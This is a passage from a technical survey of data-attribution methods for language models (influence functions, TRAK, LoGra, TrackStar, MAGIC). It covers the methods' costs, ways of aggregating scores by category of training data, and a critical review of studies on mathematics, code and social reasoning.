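where P is the matrix of random weights. The inversion now involves a matrix with a few thousand rows, which TRAK estimates from the projected gradients themselves. Within that space the method needs none of EK-FAC's independence assumptions, but it loses whatever the projection does not preserve. P itself is also a problem. According to Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, projecting the gradients of an eight-billion-parameter model down to about 4,000 numbers would take 128 terabytes of random weights. When they tried TRAK on models with more than a billion parameters, it ran out of memory.

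Choe and colleagues' own method, LoGra, projects the lists a and g separately and multiplies them afterwards, so it never builds the full gradient. Its random weights take up about one gigabyte. They used it to score a billion tokens of web text for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a single A100 graphics processor. The saved gradients took up 3.5 terabytes. LoGra then scored 79,004 pairs of queries and training texts per second, compared with 12.2 for EK-FAC. In retraining tests on much smaller models, it was slightly less accurate than EK-FAC.

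Choe and colleagues estimate that scoring the billion tokens for 256 queries with EK-FAC would take 11,300 processor-hours. At LoGra's measured speeds, saving the gradients would take about 59 hours and scoring under two more. At the $4 an hour they quote for an A100, EK-FAC would cost roughly $45,000 and LoGra $250. This somewhat overstates LoGra's advantage, because they ran EK-FAC on four queries at a time. Compressing the queries, as Grosse and colleagues did, would let many more queries share the same computation.

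### Why researchers normalise gradients

Some training examples have unusually large gradients, perhaps because the text is garbled or very surprising. Since the influence function multiplies gradients, these examples can get high scores for almost any query. Suppose one document's gradient has length 10 and a cosine of 0.1 with the query's gradient, which means the two point in only slightly similar directions. Another document's gradient has length 1 and a cosine of 0.8. The dot products are 1.0 and 0.8 times the length of the query's gradient, so the less relevant document ranks first.

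Choe and colleagues found that plain influence functions often rank such outliers at the top, so they adjusted each document's score for its self-influence, the score it gets when it is also the query. A simpler option is to scale every gradient to length one after any curvature correction, which makes the score a cosine between −1 and 1. This ranks examples by how much they would help the query for a given amount of change to the model's overall loss.

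The drawback is that a cosine does not estimate how much f would change. In the three-value example, scaling the gradients to length one gives scores of −1, −1 and +1, so the values 1 and 2 get the same score even though removing 1 raises f by more. An example with a large gradient may be an outlier, or the model may have learned a lot from it, and normalising reduces its score in both cases.

TrackStar, which Chang and colleagues used on an entire pretraining corpus, combines normalisation with most of the other techniques. It first divides each entry of a gradient by that entry's typical size, estimated from running averages the optimiser keeps during training. This stops a few parameters with huge gradients from dominating the dot product. It then projects the gradient down to 65,536 numbers, corrects for curvature and scales the result to length one. The saved gradients for the corpus's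 365 million passages contain about 24 trillion numbers, which take up about 48 terabytes at two bytes each.

TrackStar's curvature correction unusually mixes an estimate from the training gradients with one from the query gradients, giving the query estimate 90% or 99% of the weight. Chang and colleagues introduced this because their factual queries followed fixed templates, such as a place name followed by "is located in the following country", and many of the top passages merely resembled the template. The mixture makes whatever the queries have in common count less. This makes sense for tracing individual facts, but the questions in a mathematics benchmark may share the ability being studied, and the correction could remove part of that ability from the scores.

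*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* compares these methods on facts that Yu and colleagues made up, so the model could have learned them only from the fine-tuning documents. When each invented programming function was described in a single document, TRAK found that document about 90% of the time and EK-FAC 70%, while the other gradient methods did poorly. With 50 differently worded documents per function, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them and EK-FAC 45%. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the queries reduced TRAK's success rate to almost zero.

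Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the document gradients. A document's gradient combines the gradients of all its tokens, so the few that state the fact have little effect on it. On one dataset, gradient similarity found 1% of the right documents. Using log-odds gradients and counting only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised this to 100%, without using curvature. These changes may help less with abilities such as arithmetic, where the useful part of a worked solution could be spread over many tokens.

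### Following the training run

Other methods use the steps the optimiser took, so they don't need to assume that training has reached a minimum. In plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a step on example z with learning rate η changes the parameters by −η∇L(z, θ), which changes the target function by about −η∇f(θ)ᵀ∇L(z, θ). TracIn adds up gradient dot products like this one over several checkpoints. This estimates how much training on z helped at those checkpoints, but it doesn't account for how later training affected the improvement.

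Later steps can wipe out most of an example's effect. To estimate how much of a change made at step t survives until the end of training at step T, researchers multiply it by a factor for every later step:

−ηₜ ∇f(θ_T)ᵀ (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − η_{t+1}H_{t+1}) ∇L(z, θₜ)

Here I is the identity matrix and each H is the curvature for the examples used at that step. In a direction with curvature 1, a learning rate of 0.1 leaves 90% of the change after one step, 35% after ten and 0.5% after fifty. The same document can therefore score much higher if it appears late in the run than if it appears early, whereas the ordinary influence function does not depend on the order of the data.

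Calculating all of these factors takes a lot of computation. SOURCE divides the run into a few segments and treats the gradients and the curvature as constant within each, so it needs only a handful of checkpoints. MAGIC goes back through the whole run, step by step, and computes the exact derivative of f with respect to each example's weight. This derivative gives the effect that a small change in the weight would have had on f in that run, with the same random start and the same order of data. It can be inaccurate for a large change, as the formula was in the three-value example.

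MAGIC needs the state of the model at every step, which is too much to store for a long run, so it saves some states and recomputes the others. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the number of saved states grows with the square root of the length of the run, so a run of 10,000 steps would need about 100. Bergson is an open-source library that includes the first public versions of MAGIC, SOURCE and TrackStar.

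Methods that approximate the training run make errors of their own. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared scores from these methods with exact replays, in which they left an example out of one training step and repeated the rest of the run unchanged. The largest error they could remove came from assuming SGD, as the formula above does, when developers train almost all language models with AdamW. AdamW keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and uses them to set the size of each step. Leaving out an example changes those averages, so it also changes how the model responds to later examples.

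Deng and colleagues derived a version of the formula for AdamW and measured the rank correlation of both versions with the replays:

| Model and learning rate | Formula for SGD | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The AdamW version is more accurate in every test, but it still does poorly at the higher learning rate on Llama. Most of the remaining error comes from treating the response at each training step as linear, and random differences in the hardware's arithmetic add only a little. Larger steps make the linear approximation worse, and the errors build up over the rest of the run, so scores are least reliable for examples from early in a long run with a high learning rate. Pretraining runs are long, and Deng and colleagues tested no model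 larger than a billion parameters.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared the AdamW formula with MAGIC on GPT-2 in *dattri-LLM*, a software library partly by the same researchers. The two agreed with the replays about equally well (0.845 and 0.833), and the AdamW formula took less time. But this run had 512 short texts in batches of 32, only 16 steps, and the approximation works best on short runs. The replays also keep the random start and the order of the data fixed, so none of these figures shows whether the scores would hold for a new run.

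### Learning from many retrained models

Datamodels are one of the methods that retrain a model on many subsets of the data instead of using gradients. The simpler model that researchers fit to the results is usually linear, and it predicts f from which examples were in the subset:

f(S) ≈ b + Σ wᵢ, summed over the examples i in the subset S

The weight wᵢ is the score of example i. It estimates how much including the example changes f, averaged over many choices of the other training data. A gradient method instead describes one model trained on one dataset.

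In the three-value example, training on {1, 2} gives f = −3.125, training on {1, 6} gives −0.125, and training on {2, 6} gives 0. Replacing 2 with 6 while keeping 1 raises f by 3, and replacing 1 with 2 while keeping 6 raises it by 0.125. These differences rank the values in the same order as the influence scores, but they come from real training results.

Datamodels assume that the effects of training examples add up, but they need no assumption about convergence, curvature or small changes. They require enough training runs to separate each example's effect from chance. Researchers studying large language models therefore use datamodels mainly on small stand-in models, or fit weights to a few categories of data instead of to single examples.

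### What the calculations cost in 2026

Liu and colleagues timed dattri-LLM on four H200 GPUs, using Qwen models and 512-token texts. The figures are the number of texts scored per second, for one query with the smaller models and four queries with the largest.

| Parameters | Gradient similarity | EK-FAC on projected gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 613 | 337 |
| 3 billion | 186 | 116 |
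| 14 billion | 49.9 | 38.6 |
| 110 billion | 6.9 | 5.6 |

Correcting for curvature makes the calculation only about a fifth slower for the largest model, which is little reason to leave it out. With a seven-billion-parameter model, EK-FAC scored about 84 texts per second on four processors. At that rate, a fine-tuning set of 175,000 texts would take 35 minutes, a billion tokens about six and a half hours, and OLMo-2's 4.6 trillion training tokens more than three years.

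Bergson's EK-FAC processed only 0.5 texts per second on the same seven-billion-parameter model. Much of that difference comes from the approximation, because Bergson used the full curvature matrices for each layer, while dattri-LLM projected both short lists in each gradient down to 64 numbers. For plain gradient similarity, dattri-LLM was 1.4 to 8.9 times as fast as Bergson. Memory also limits the size of model that each method can handle. On a machine with eight A100 processors, Quirke and colleagues could run gradient similarity on a 72-billion-parameter model, but EK-FAC only on a 14-billion-parameter one.

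Even MAGIC is now practical for some fine-tuning runs. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens and used MAGIC to score every token for its effect on a multiple-choice biosecurity benchmark. They reduced the computation by using LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model and leaves the original parameters fixed. Retraining without the top-scoring 10% of tokens raised the loss on the benchmark by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when a random 10% was removed.

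In Quirke and colleagues' retraining test on GPT-2, MAGIC was far more accurate than SOURCE, which was followed by EK-FAC and then TrackStar. They therefore advise using the method closest to MAGIC that the budget allows. But MAGIC and SOURCE need states saved during training, and the developers of many open models, including Llama and Qwen, release only the final parameters. Other researchers can save these states when they fine-tune such a model themselves, but to study its pretraining they need methods that use a single checkpoint.

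## Combining scores by category

Researchers seldom draw conclusions from the scores of single examples, partly because those scores are noisy. Removing one document from a large corpus hardly changes the finished model, and *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) suggests that this is why influence functions gave noisy rankings in its tests on GPT-2. If the errors in different documents' scores are independent, averaging 100 scores reduces the error to a tenth.

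The other reason is that developers can act on a category. They can collect more tutorials or fewer product pages, but they can't do much with the knowledge that one particular web page helped with arithmetic. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (*Organize the Web*, 2025) sorted web pages by topic and format and changed the proportions of each in the training data of one-billion-parameter models. Average accuracy on nine benchmarks rose from 51.6% to 54.6%. They found the new proportions by training hundreds of small models, without influence scores, so the result shows only that categories are worth adjusting.

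### Five rules and the questions they answer

In the table, I(z) is the score of example z, n is the number of examples in the category, and N is the number in the whole dataset.

| Rule | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1/n) Σ I(z) | Would one more example like these help? |
| Total | Σ I(z) | How much did the whole category help? |
| Share of the top k | (examples from the category in the top k) / k | Where do the most helpful examples come from? |
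| Enrichment | (share of the top k) / (n/N) | Does the category supply more of the top examples than its size predicts? |
| Standardised mean | (1/n) Σ (I(z) − μ)/σ | Does the category help this benchmark more than the average example does? |

The sums run over the examples in the category, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all N scores for the same benchmark or question. Dividing the total by N and reversing its sign gives the predicted effect of removing the category. This prediction assumes that the effects of the category's documents add up, which they often don't.

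Each rule can rank a different category first. Suppose category A has 10 examples that each score 2, category B has 1,000 that each score 0.5, and category C has 100, of which 10 score 8 and 90 score −0.5.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | **2** | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Total | 20 | **500** | 35 |
| Share of the top ten | 0% | 0% | **100%** |
| Enrichment in the top ten | 0 | 0 | **11.1** |
| Standardised mean | **1.9** | 0 | −0.2 |

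A developer who has to drop one category should not drop B, because losing it would do the most damage. A developer with room for a few more documents should look for ones like those in A, though ten examples are weak evidence of what the next ones will be like. C's top ranking is mainly a reason to read its ten best documents and find out how they differ from the other 90.

Enrichment depends heavily on k. If we count the top 20 instead of the top 10, all of A's examples are included, so A's enrichment rises from 0 to 55.5 and C's falls to 5.6. The maximum enrichment is also lower for large categories. B makes up 90% of the data, so its enrichment can't exceed 1.11 even if it fills every place. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* looked for the training texts that most helped a batch of ArXiv papers, and found that ArXiv papers' share of the top 1,000 was 50 times their share of the data.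 An enrichment of 50 is possible only for a category that makes up at most 2% of the data.

With enrichment, a category can't rank high just by being common. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, used it to study LESS, which selects fine-tuning examples by gradient similarity. LESS had chosen 5% of a pool of 270,000 examples for each of three benchmarks. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, examples answered with a single letter were 3.7 times as common in the selection as in the pool. For BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, examples with written-out reasoning were 2.4 times as common in the selection. A researcher who had labelled the examples only by subject would have missed this, and might have attributed the scores to subject matter.

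Standardising helps when comparing benchmarks, because their raw scores can differ greatly in size. In *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) scored a dataset of mathematics, coding and logic problems against seven benchmarks. The average score was much higher for MMLU than for BIG-Bench Hard, although MMLU has less in common with the dataset. Selecting by raw scores favoured MMLU more than any other benchmark, yet in two of three comparisons the resulting model did slightly worse on MMLU than one trained on a random selection. Dai and colleagues therefore standardise the scores for each benchmark question separately, which stops a few questions with large scores from dominating the average.

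But standardised scores are easy to misread. Category B scores zero because its examples are exactly average, even though the model would lose more benchmark performance without B than without A or C. Category C has a negative score even though its examples help on average.

### Who assigns the labels

Kou and colleagues could label an example by the dataset it came from, but pages from a web crawl come without labels. The most common scheme for labeling web text is now WebOrganizer, which Wettig and colleagues built for the experiment above. It gives each page one of 24 topics, such as Health or Travel, and one of 24 formats, such as Tutorial, News Article or Product Page, for 576 combinations. Other researchers also use it to describe their data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), for example, uses the labels to compare what different selection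 methods keep.

Topic and format are nearly independent. Their normalised mutual information is about 0.10, on a scale from 0 (one label gives no information about the other) to 1 (one label determines the other). Wettig and colleagues also used a computer to group similar pages into 24 clusters without predefined categories. The clusters matched the topics fairly well (0.46) but the formats hardly at all (0.13), so a researcher who averaged scores by cluster could easily miss a difference between tutorials and news articles.

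Labelling a whole corpus with a large language model would cost too much, so Wettig and colleagues trained a small classifier for topics and another for formats. Each learned from a million labels by Llama-3.1-8B and then from 80,000 by the much larger Llama-3.1-405B. They tested the classifiers on pages where the large model was at least 75% confident of its own label:

| | Topics | Formats |
|---|---|---|
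| Pages that met the confidence threshold | 86% | 79% |
| Classifier agrees with the large model | 93.5% | 91.8% |
| Same, for the worst category | 87.1% | 80.5% |
| Large model agrees with itself on a second try | 98% | 97% |

On the second try, the large model saw the categories and the worked examples in a different order. These are good results, but they measure how often the classifiers agree with another model, and only on the clearer pages. A seventh of the pages were left out of the topic test and a fifth out of the format test, and the classifiers probably do worse on those pages.

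Even a small error rate can distort the score of a small category. If a classifier puts 1% of B's examples into A by mistake, A gains ten examples that score 0.5, and its mean falls from 2 to 1.25. Random mistakes like this make categories look more alike than they are. Mistakes that depend on the text can make them look more different. If a classifier put the best mathematics tutorials under Academic Writing, academic writing would appear more useful than it is.

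Correct labels can mislead too, because a category's name doesn't always describe its contents. WebOrganizer's Education & Jobs category covers teaching methods, training and academic life, but a mathematics lesson goes under Science & Technology. A low score for Education & Jobs would therefore be weak evidence about the value of lessons. Science & Technology also includes biology and engineering, so we can't tell from its score whether mathematics in particular supports an ability.

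### Sampling, length and extreme scores

Categories of web text vary widely in size, so researchers often score the same number of examples from each. This keeps large categories from filling the top of the ranking and gives small ones enough examples for a usable mean. But a category's total is then meaningful only if the researcher calculates it by multiplying the mean by the category's true size. Simply adding up the scores of ten examples from each category would give A a total of 20 and B a total of 5, regardless of the categories' true sizes.

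Very small samples can mislead when a few documents have most of the influence. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which estimates what data sources are worth, averages the scores of up to five documents per source. Five documents drawn at random from C would miss all of the high-scoring ones 58% of the time, and their mean would then be −0.5, which would make C seem harmful. Otherwise, the mean would be at least 1.2, more than three times C's true mean.

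A document's length also affects its score. Suppose each token adds 0.001. If the method adds up the tokens, a 2,000-token article scores 2 and a 200-token forum post scores 0.2, so articles look ten times as valuable, even though a developer with room for a fixed number of tokens would gain as much from either. Dividing by length corrects this example, but real token gradients point in different directions and partly cancel out. The average gradient therefore tends to be smaller for longer texts, so dividing by length favours short ones.

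Scaling every gradient to the same magnitude should remove this bias, but Dai and colleagues still found signs of it after doing this. Across six of their seven benchmarks, those with shorter answers tended to have higher average scores (a correlation of −0.77). The pattern was much less clear among questions from the same benchmark, and the seventh benchmark didn't fit it, so answer length is only part of the explanation.

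Averaging over tokens also lowers the score of a long document that has only one useful sentence, so a category of long reference pages could score poorly even though it contains the relevant facts. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* found this problem of long documents scoring low with invented facts.

A category's mean can also depend on a handful of documents. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* found that most scores were close to zero while a few were far higher. Min, Chen and Li (2026) addressed a similar problem in *GRASP* by replacing one factor x in their score with sign(x) · log(1 + |x|), which shrinks large values much more than small ones. Applying this function to the scores in the three-category example keeps the documents in the same order but changes C's mean from 0.35 to −0.15. Whether C helps or harms on average thus depends on how much weight ten documents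 get. Reporting C's median of −0.5 alongside its mean would warn the reader of this.

### Cancelling effects and duplicates

C's low mean combines two groups with opposite effects, one with a mean of 8 and the other with a mean of −0.5. Splitting the category would separate them, but the researcher has to know where to split it. Crossing topics with formats is one way to look for a split, though many of WebOrganizer's 576 combinations would contain too few scored documents for a reliable mean.

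Charts can also hide negative effects. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* leaves out sources with a negative total and shows each remaining source's total as a percentage of their sum. If three sources had totals of 60, 40 and −50, the chart would show 60% and 40% and omit the harmful source. Min and colleagues do show negative categories, but they scale the positive and negative scores separately at each checkpoint. For SciQ, a set of science questions, articles scored as helpful, and legal notices, support pages and FAQs as harmful. Readers can compare the harmful categories with each other, but they can't tell whether their combined effect was large or tiny relative to that of the helpful ones.

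Duplicates inflate some category scores. If the ten highest-scoring documents are copies of one page, their category fills the top ten because of a single text. Exact copies are easy to remove before ranking, but reworded versions are harder to catch. Duplicates can also inflate category totals, which count every copy in full even when the later ones teach the model little. The second-order version of the method in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* accounts for similar examples in the same training batch, so that copies share the value between them.

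### How category scores change during training

A category of training examples can help a model at one stage of training and harm it at another. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, show this in a small network that learns the features of animals and plants. While the network is learning to tell animals from plants, training on "dog" also helps it with "sparrow". Later, when it is learning to tell mammals from birds, training on "dog" makes it worse at "sparrow". Retraining without the "dog" example gave the same pattern. Removing examples only for short periods had the largest effect at the stage where the score had peaked. Adding up scores over a whole run could therefore give a total near zero for data that had large but opposite effects at different stages.

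The usefulness of a data source also changes as a language model trains. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* trained a small GPT-2 model on the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources, and tracked which sources helped with a mathematical text. General web pages helped for the first few steps, then did harm, and ended up with almost no effect, while ArXiv papers contributed far more than their share of the data. *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports that the most useful data for programming tasks changes during training, and *TiKMiX* (2025) reports the same for the most useful mixture of data sources.

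The most detailed study is by Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*. Their score is task-agnostic, meaning that it doesn't use a benchmark. It measures how much closer a training step takes the model to its final parameters, θ*:

‖θ* − θₜ‖² − ‖θ* − θₜ₊₁‖²

Here θₜ and θₜ₊₁ are the parameters before and after the step. Nishida and colleagues divide this quantity among the examples in the batch according to their gradients. A positive score means that the example moved the model towards where it ended up, but the example may not have improved any particular ability.

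They applied the score to 18 training runs of Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile, with 154 saved checkpoints per run. An automatic classifier sorted the training examples into 26 subject areas. For each interval between checkpoints, they scored 100 examples from every area and recorded which areas the top and bottom 5% of scores came from. Each of these groups contains only 130 examples, so an area would have about five examples in each by chance, give or take two. To reduce this noise, they plotted averages over ten intervals.

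In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, science and computing made up a large part of the bottom group during the first half of training. Later they became less common in that group and more common in the top group, while books and literature became more common in the bottom group. Nishida and colleagues describe this as a shift from literature early in training to science and technology later.

The shift looks less general when models of different sizes are compared. The bottom group changed similarly in all models with at least 410 million parameters, but in the two smaller models, science and computing became more common in that group towards the end. The top group showed no single trend across the six sizes. Nishida and colleagues suggest that small models may go through the same stages more slowly.

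Chance differences between runs mattered less. Nishida and colleagues compared three runs at each of two model sizes, with different random starts and data orders. They also compared runs that varied only the random start or only the data order. The patterns were broadly the same, although changing the data order made slightly more difference than changing the random start. One run with 410 million parameters gave a very different result, but its training had gone wrong.

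The scores are least accurate early in training. Nishida and colleagues estimated them from saved checkpoints and, for the smallest model, compared the estimates with an exact calculation. The rank correlation was 0.59 early in training, 0.81 in the middle and 0.95 late, so the evidence for literature's early advantage is weaker than the evidence for the later results. The effect of subject is also hard to separate from the effect of difficulty. In the middle of training, texts that a fully trained model predicted poorly contributed more than texts it predicted well, and technical writing may contain more of the hard texts.

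The ranking of examples also depends on the choice of final checkpoint. Using step 140,000 of 143,000 as the endpoint left the ranking almost unchanged (a rank correlation of 0.997), but using step 70,000 gave a correlation of −0.17. Part of that drop was inevitable, because three of the five intervals in the comparison came after step 70,000, when the model was moving away from that checkpoint.

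Nishida and colleagues then repeated the analysis for four subject areas, using the model's loss on unseen texts from each area as the target. The shift from literature to science did not appear consistently. With science as the target, science examples were heavily over-represented in the top group early in training, when the task-agnostic score had placed many of them at the bottom.

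## What category scores have shown about mathematics, code and social reasoning

Researchers have used category scores to study simple mathematics, programming and social reasoning. They tested some of their findings by changing the model and measuring the result, but these tests are weaker than they first appear.

### Simple mathematics and the prominence of code

In 2024, Ruis and colleagues studied two models from Cohere's Command R family, using questions that, like the models, are modest by current standards. They scored the pretraining documents for each question with EK-FAC, then measured how well the scores correlated between pairs of questions.

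When two questions needed the same type of calculation, such as finding a slope, a document that helped with one tended to help with the other. Scores were nearly unrelated between two factual questions, and between a factual question and a mathematical one. Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models use mostly different documents for each fact, but draw on the same procedural knowledge for mathematical questions of the same type.

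It helps to see what this correlation measures. Write v_a = H⁻¹∇f_a for question a. A document with loss gradient g then gets the score −v_aᵀg, and the correlation between the scores for questions a and b is

v_aᵀ C v_b / √(v_aᵀ C v_a · v_bᵀ C v_b)

where C is the covariance matrix of the document gradients. If C is roughly proportional to H, which is a common approximation, the top line is proportional to ∇f_aᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f_b. That is the estimated effect on question a of training on question b. A high correlation therefore suggests that the model answers both questions with overlapping parameters, which is good evidence against separate memorisation of each answer. But it says little about which documents taught the procedure. Another large sample with a similar C would give much the same correlation, even if it left out the most useful documents.

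Per nat of answer, individual documents had less influence on the mathematical questions than on the factual ones, and their total influence varied less from question to question. The difference was clearer in the larger model. This, too, is what we would expect if many documents each contribute a little to a calculation while a few matter a lot for a particular fact.

Ruis and colleagues compared the sources of the top-ranked documents with those of the whole sample. For the mathematical questions, Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites with many programming questions, was more than ten times as common near the top as in the whole sample. Other sources of code were about twice as common. But code was also over-represented at the bottom of the rankings, among the documents that most reduced the likelihood of the answers.

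Code could appear at both ends of the rankings without helping on average. Suppose the scores of code documents average zero, like those of other documents, but have twice the standard deviation. If the top group starts at three times the other documents' standard deviation, a code document is about 50 times as likely as another document to be in it, and the same holds for the matching bottom group. The rankings therefore suggest that code affects mathematical answers more than most text does, but finding out whether it helps or hurts overall would require the average score or a model pretrained without code. Kou and colleagues go too far when they cite the study as showing that code in pretraining plays a critical role in mathematical reasoning.

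Ruis and colleagues ran their retraining tests on fine-tuning data for reading comprehension rather than on code. The five million documents they examined are a small sample of the models' pretraining data, and they studied only a few types of calculation. The evidence for shared procedures is therefore stronger than the evidence for any recommendation about how much code to include in training data.

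### Harder mathematics, easier programming

Fine-tuning takes much less computation than pretraining, so Kou and colleagues could train again on a different mixture of data. Their first experiment used Llama-3-8B, with mathematics problems from MetaMathQA and programming tasks from OSS-Instruct, a machine-written dataset. MetaMathQA contains rewritten versions of problems from GSM8K and from MATH, a collection of competition problems, with short solutions written by GPT-3.5. They scored all the examples with EK-FAC, once for GSM8K and once for MBPP.

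The highest-scoring examples for each benchmark came mostly from its own subject, but many programming tasks also scored fairly high for GSM8K, and many mathematics problems scored fairly high for MBPP. Kou and colleagues concluded that each subject can help the other. They concentrated on examples with positive scores, so their results show that some programming tasks appear to help mathematics, but not whether programming tasks help on balance.

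Kou and colleagues then averaged the scores by category. Python tasks had the highest average for MBPP, as expected for a Python benchmark. Among the mathematics problems, the most helpful for MBPP were those rewritten to include an unknown x, and problems from MATH scored higher than the simpler word problems from GSM8K. Within MATH, the hardest two of the five difficulty levels had the highest averages for both GSM8K and MBPP. They suggest that hard problems teach longer chains of reasoning and that formal notation carries over to code.

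Length is another possible explanation, because the influence formula adds up the gradients of all the tokens and harder problems usually have longer solutions. Comparing problems whose solutions are the same length would help separate the two explanations.

The second experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Bespoke-Stratos-17k, a set of 17,000 mathematics and programming problems with long worked solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It also used harder benchmarks, namely AIME (an American school competition), MATH500 (500 problems sampled from MATH) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems). For mathematical reasoning, hard problems in both subjects had the highest average scores. For programming, hard mathematics again scored higher than easy mathematics, but easy programming tasks scored higher than hard ones.

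The result for easy programming tasks is the most surprising. Kou and colleagues propose that simple tasks show the structure of a program more clearly, while the mathematics supplies the logic. The way the scores were calculated might also contribute. To save memory, they cut sequences off after 4,096 tokens, and DeepSeek-R1 often reasons at length before it writes the final program. If they used the same limit for scoring, it would have removed the program from many hard tasks but not from easy ones. Comparing easy tasks with hard ones would then partly mean comparing actual code with reasoning about code.

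### Retraining on the recommended mixture

Kou and colleagues tested the averages by changing the mixture. They replaced easy mathematics problems with harder ones from a larger collection and hard programming tasks with easier ones, keeping the total at 17,000. They also tried easier mathematics with harder programming. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Model and training mixture | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench |
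|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, original | 10.0 | 6.7 | 77.2 | 33.8 |
| 7B, reversed | 13.0 | 10.0 | 76.4 | 30.0 |
| 7B, recommended | 20.0 | 16.7 | 78.2 | 35.3 |
| 14B, original | 20.0 | 13.3 | 84.4 | 45.3 |
| 14B, reversed | 20.0 | 23.3 | 83.0 | 43.8 |
| 14B, recommended | 23.0 | 23.3 | 84.4 | 45.5 |

The recommended mixture doubled the 7B model's accuracy on AIME 2024, the main result, but the exam had only 30 questions and the model went from three correct answers to six. Even if it still solved the original three, an exact test would give a p-value of 0.25. On LiveCodeBench, which then had 400 problems, accuracy rose from 33.8% to 35.3%, a gain of six problems. The standard error of that difference is about 3.4 percentage points if we ignore which problems each model solved.

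If difficulty matters in the way the scores suggest, the reversed mixture should have done worse than the original. It did on MATH500 and LiveCodeBench, at both model sizes. On AIME it did better than the original in three of four comparisons and tied in the fourth, and at 14B it matched the recommended mixture on AIME 2025. The replacement problems may have been better in some other way, or AIME may be too small to distinguish the mixtures. Kou and colleagues give only one result per mixture, without error bars or repeated training runs, so we can't tell these explanations apart.

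The recommendation still has some support, since the recommended mixture did better than the original in seven of the eight comparisons and tied in the eighth. The programming result is more convincing than the mathematics result, because LiveCodeBench has more questions than AIME and the reversed mixture did worse on it at both sizes. But each mixture changed the mathematics and the programming together, so even a reliable gain would not show which change caused it. Repeating the training several times and changing one subject at a time would be a much better test.

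Kou and colleagues also scored parts of the solutions. They found that passages where DeepSeek-R1 reaches a correct answer and then looks for another approach had positive influence on both math and code, although other researchers had dismissed such passages as overthinking. When they removed these passages from the training data and fine-tuned again, accuracy fell from 77.2% to 73.8% on MATH500 (17 questions) and from 33.8% to 32.0% on LiveCodeBench (seven problems). The drop on MATH500 is more persuasive than the gain on AIME, but removing the passages also shortened the training solutions, which may itself have lowered accuracy. Removing a similar amount of other text would show whether these passages are especially useful.

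The rankings also depended a lot on the benchmark questions. Using the ranking from 100 questions as the reference, Kou and colleagues measured its correlation with rankings from fewer questions:

| Number of questions | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| 25 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

With a correlation of 0.60 or 0.70, many examples can still change rank, although the paper describes these results as stable. For programming, going from 25 questions to 50 did not improve the agreement. If the 50 questions were half of the 100, their ranking would correlate at about 0.7 with the ranking from all 100 even if the two halves gave unrelated rankings.

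Averaging over thousands of training examples reduces errors that differ from one example to the next, but it may not solve this problem, because all the examples are scored on the same benchmark questions. If the 100 questions happen to involve a lot of string handling, every training example about strings will score higher. Kou and colleagues would have to recompute the category averages with different questions to find out how much the choice of questions matters.

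### Social reasoning and 576 kinds of text

In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) applied category scores to social reasoning. They studied OLMo3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and Dolma 3, its public pretraining corpus of about 1.26 billion unique documents. They gave WebOrganizer's topic and format labels to the 1.1 billion documents from web pages and PDFs. They did not label or analyze the corpus's separate collections of code and mathematics, so their results can't be used to check what Ruis and colleagues found about code in general.

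Matlin and colleagues sampled 5.68 million documents from 576 cells, each a combination of topic and format. They took 10,000 documents from each cell, or every document if the cell had fewer. They calculated the scores with Bergson's version of TrackStar and, like Ruis and colleagues, combined document gradients from the base model with query gradients from its instruction-tuned version. They averaged the scores in each cell and standardised the 576 averages for each benchmark, so a cell at +1 is one standard deviation above the average cell.

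The study used four multiple-choice benchmarks to separate the effect of subject from that of task type. SocialIQA and ARC-Challenge test social and scientific reasoning, while the social-science and STEM parts of MMLU test knowledge of the two areas. In the study's August 2026 revision, SocialIQA's scores across the 576 cells correlated with those of the other three benchmarks at no more than 0.21, while those three correlated with one another at 0.76 to 0.86. If subject mattered most, the two social benchmarks should have depended on similar cells, and their scores should have correlated more strongly.

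| Benchmark | Highest-scoring format | Literature × Customer Support cell |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | Customer Support (+1.07) | +16.0 |
| MMLU social sciences | Documentation (+2.40) | −7.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | Documentation (+1.97) | −1.9 |
| MMLU STEM | Documentation (+2.29) | −5.8 |

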